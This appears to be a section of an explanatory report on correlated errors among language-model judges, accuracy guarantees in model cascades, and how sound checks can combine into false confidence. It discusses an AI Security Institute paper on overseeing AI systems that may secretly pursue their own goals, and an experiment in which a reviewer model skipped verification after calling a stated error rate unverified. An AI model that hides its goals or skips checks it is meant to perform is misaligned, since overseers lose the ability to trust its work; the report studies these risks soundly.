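Models from different companies make correlated errors, so treating their errors as independent may be a poor approximation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even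 when those models came from different developers and had different designs.

In a yes/no task, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. What matters there is how often they are wrong about the same document. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that, for yes/no answers, is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

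where "by chance" means for two models with the same accuracy and independent mistakes. This adjustment is necessary because two models that are each 90% accurate agree at least 81% of the time by chance. In the opening example, the measure is 0 if the models' mistakes are independent and 0.51 if they share 5%, although agreement is 92% in both cases. To calculate it, an analyst has to know the models' accuracy, which takes correct answers. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

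Recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors when they chose the better of two responses. The fourth column shows how many judges with independent errors would estimate an average error rate as precisely as the models do, using Kish's formula for interviewers applied to models.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
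|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from different companies, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining strong and weak models gave the most independent evidence but not the most accurate vote, because the weak models were often wrong.

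The cause of the high correlation is unknown, but part of it may come from errors in the answer key. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, every good model will be marked wrong on those questions, which would account for more than a third of an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers barely affected the correlation, but they tested this only on the weaker models, which make far more mistakes of their own. They also fine-tuned some small models on preferences to test whether such training makes errors more alike, and the correlation fell slightly.

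*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports similar results with somewhat older models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Weighting votes by accuracy or using the Dawid–Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' mistakes may be defensible readings.

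Voting can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a company without an answer key can't tell which model is best.

A company can use a published correlation to see how much its own estimate depends on independence. If two models have the same error rate *e*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they disagree on a share 2 × *e* × (1 − *e*) × (1 − ρ) of letters. With 8% disagreement, that gives:

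| Error correlation | Error rate of each model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% |
| 0.2 | 5.3% |
| 0.56 | 10.1% |
| 0.7 | 15.8% |

The correlation on complaint letters could differ from any of the published values, so the table shows a range of possibilities, not an estimate.

If one person has clearance to read even 100 letters, a random sample of the letters on which the models agree would be especially informative. Reading only disputed letters would reveal none of the mistakes the models share. If the models shared a mistake on 5% of the agreed letters, the reader would find about five wrong answers in the sample. If the reader found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of wrong answers among agreed letters.

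### Software that guarantees its accuracy

Some database software now comes with a promised level of accuracy, without using any human labels. It saves money by using two models. A cheap model scores every letter from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to describe a hazard. The software marks letters that score above an upper threshold "yes" and those below a lower threshold "no", and sends the rest to a stronger, more expensive model. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade and the stronger model the oracle.

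The thresholds are difficult to choose. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) describes a method called BARGAIN, which in its basic form uses a single threshold for the cheap model's confidence in its answer. It starts with the most confident answers, has the oracle label a sample of those documents, and tests whether the two models' answers match often enough. If they do, it lowers the threshold and samples again, stopping when the test fails. A user might ask for answers that match the oracle's at least 90% of the time, with at most a 10% chance of missing that target because of an unlucky sample. BARGAIN used up to 86% fewer oracle calls than an earlier method, SUPG.

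*ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such guarantees hold by running each system 1,000 times on each of 42 benchmarks, including court opinions, patents and medical papers. In the results below, the target was 95%, and a system was allowed to miss it in at most 5% of runs.

| System | Target | Benchmarks on which it missed the target too often |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | Precision and recall | 90.5% |
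| ScaleDoc | F1 | 64.3% |
| BARGAIN, two-threshold version | Precision and recall | 0% |
| ACTIS | Precision and recall | 0% |

LOTUS often missed its target by a wide margin. The lower of its precision and recall had a median of 60%. ScaleDoc's median F1 was 0.945, just under the target, but its worst was 0.09.

Marchant and colleagues identify several likely causes. LOTUS uses a margin-of-error formula that shrinks to zero when every sampled letter above a threshold is a true case. If all 20 sampled letters are true cases, it estimates precision as exactly 100%, although up to about 14% of the letters above the threshold could still be false alarms. It also tries many thresholds without adequately correcting for the chance that one passes by luck. It samples high-scoring documents more heavily, but its code omits the weights that would correct for this when it estimates precision. The ScaleDoc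 paper derives a safety margin, but ScaleDoc's code never subtracts that margin or uses the failure rate the user chose.

These explanations come from reading the papers and briefly looking at the code, not from experiments that fixed one fault at a time. The auditors also designed a competing system and rewrote part of LOTUS to speed it up. However, Zeighami and colleagues had already found cases in which SUPG, the method LOTUS builds on, missed its target more than 75% of the time, when the allowed failure rate was 10%.

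ACTIS, the auditors' own system, has the oracle label documents in small batches and stops when more labels would cost more than they save. Its tests remain valid no matter how often the software checks the results. BARGAIN needed up to 5.1 times as many oracle calls. The savings depend heavily on the cheap model, and they also vary by question. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the cheap model and a 95% target, ACTIS sent about 15% of documents to the oracle for one question about medical papers, 71% for a question about encyclopedia articles, and all of them for another medical question.

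In all these promises, "accuracy" means agreement with the oracle. The audit counted every answer from GPT-5.6 Terra as correct, and *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of definition to compare four cascade systems. If a cascade matches the oracle on 95% of letters and the oracle is right on 92%, the cascade could be right on anywhere from 87% to 97%. When both models make the same mistake, the software counts it as a success, so a cascade of two similar models can look very accurate. An overall agreement target is also a weak test for rare categories.

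A pipeline may contain several such filters. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) sets targets for the pipeline's final result, as Kotte's PASC does by another method. Suppose a company wants to keep 90% of the letters that are about its own products and also describe a hazard. If two filters shared the target equally, each would need a recall of about 95%. But if the product filter misses almost no letters, the hazard filter needs only about 90% and can use a cheaper model. Stretto searches for the cheapest combination that meets the overall target on a sample. It ran 1.6 times as fast as competing systems on average.

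Stretto compares plans against a "golden plan", which uses the best available model for every step. On 15 tasks with human labels, the golden plan closely matched the labels, but using it as the standard occasionally led Stretto to miss the target slightly. Sanmartino and colleagues therefore recommend tuning against human labels when the stakes are high. Marchant and colleagues, who did not include Stretto in their audit, doubt its guarantee because it chooses a plan and judges it on the same sample, which tends to make the chosen plan look better than it is.

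### When sound checks add up to false confidence

An overseer may have to combine separate checks of each stage. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines this problem in a setting with much higher stakes. It considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable AI system is safe to use. Someone then has to combine the many results into one estimate of the risk.

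They argue that this estimate can be badly overconfident even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty. In their example, an agent produces ten papers, each with evidence that the next system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. The risk looks very low if the papers are independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave and that theory is wrong, they all fail.

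For example, suppose the odds that a system is safe start at 1 to 1, and each result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. Ten independent results raise the odds of safety to 59,049 to 1. If the results all follow from one shared assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single result, which would raise the odds only to 3 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to five reports on the stages of a complaint pipeline. Suppose each stage shifts the final share by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and its report is correct about this. If the five shifts are unrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of 2.2 points and a 95% margin of about 4.4. If they all come from the same misunderstanding of "hazard", the margin is 9.8 points, though each report would be the same in either case.

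Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones. Copies of one model share their training, and they can produce more results than anyone can check for hidden connections. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that human reviewers don't notice. Relying on only a few key papers would make the results easier to combine, but the conclusion would then depend heavily on whoever selected those papers.

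The paper's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure the size of the effect. The correlations between models' errors support its premise, although they come from short questions rather than research projects. A company that can label a random sample avoids most of the problem, because it can check the final share against those labels without combining separate pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety researchers can't do the equivalent, which would mean letting a possibly dangerous system act freely to see what it does. A company with no labels has to combine evidence as safety researchers do, though with less at stake.

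### What model checkers do well

Model checkers are cheap enough to run on every document. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), more than 500 sessions of drafting and reviewing short financial briefs cost $9.27 at list prices, or less than two cents each. At that rate, checking 100,000 letters would cost less than $2,000, while people would need 3,300 hours to read them. Full coverage matters most for rare events. A second model that reads every letter may find some of the 40 battery fires that the earlier pipeline missed, and a small random sample would probably miss them too. Finding them is useful even if the company can't tell how many fires are still undetected.

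A check against the source also depends less on what models have in common. Singh and Pawar's handoff checks, for example, compared figures with reference values and caught most of the planted errors. Ordinary code can confirm that every letter has exactly one answer, that a quoted passage appears in the letter, and that the percentages in the summary match the table. Such code doesn't repeat a language model's misreadings, but it can't determine whether the quoted passage describes a hazard.

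Lijo's experiment tested how thoroughly a model checks when it has access to the source. The briefs gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. Each contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. When the number of lookups was fixed, it caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

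In another part of the experiment, the reviewer chose how many lookups to make. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each error that reached the client as ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the instructions included the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this calculation. It checked nothing in three quarters of the drafts at a 2% error rate, every line in just over half of them at 5%, and every line in all of them at 10% and above.

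Lijo then gave it 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%.

| Error rate in the instructions | Drafts with no lookups | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

With the false rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft and missed nine of the 12 planted errors. It still corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error, so it was no worse at recognising them. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

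This is a small test of one model, with planted errors and unusually explicit costs. Given those costs, skipping the check was the cheaper choice at a stated error rate of 3%. But a pipeline's operator could easily create the same situation by telling a checker that earlier stages are 97% accurate, when the checker's job is to find out whether they are. The operator can prevent this by leaving the accuracy claim out of the instructions and having code require a fixed set of lookups for every document.
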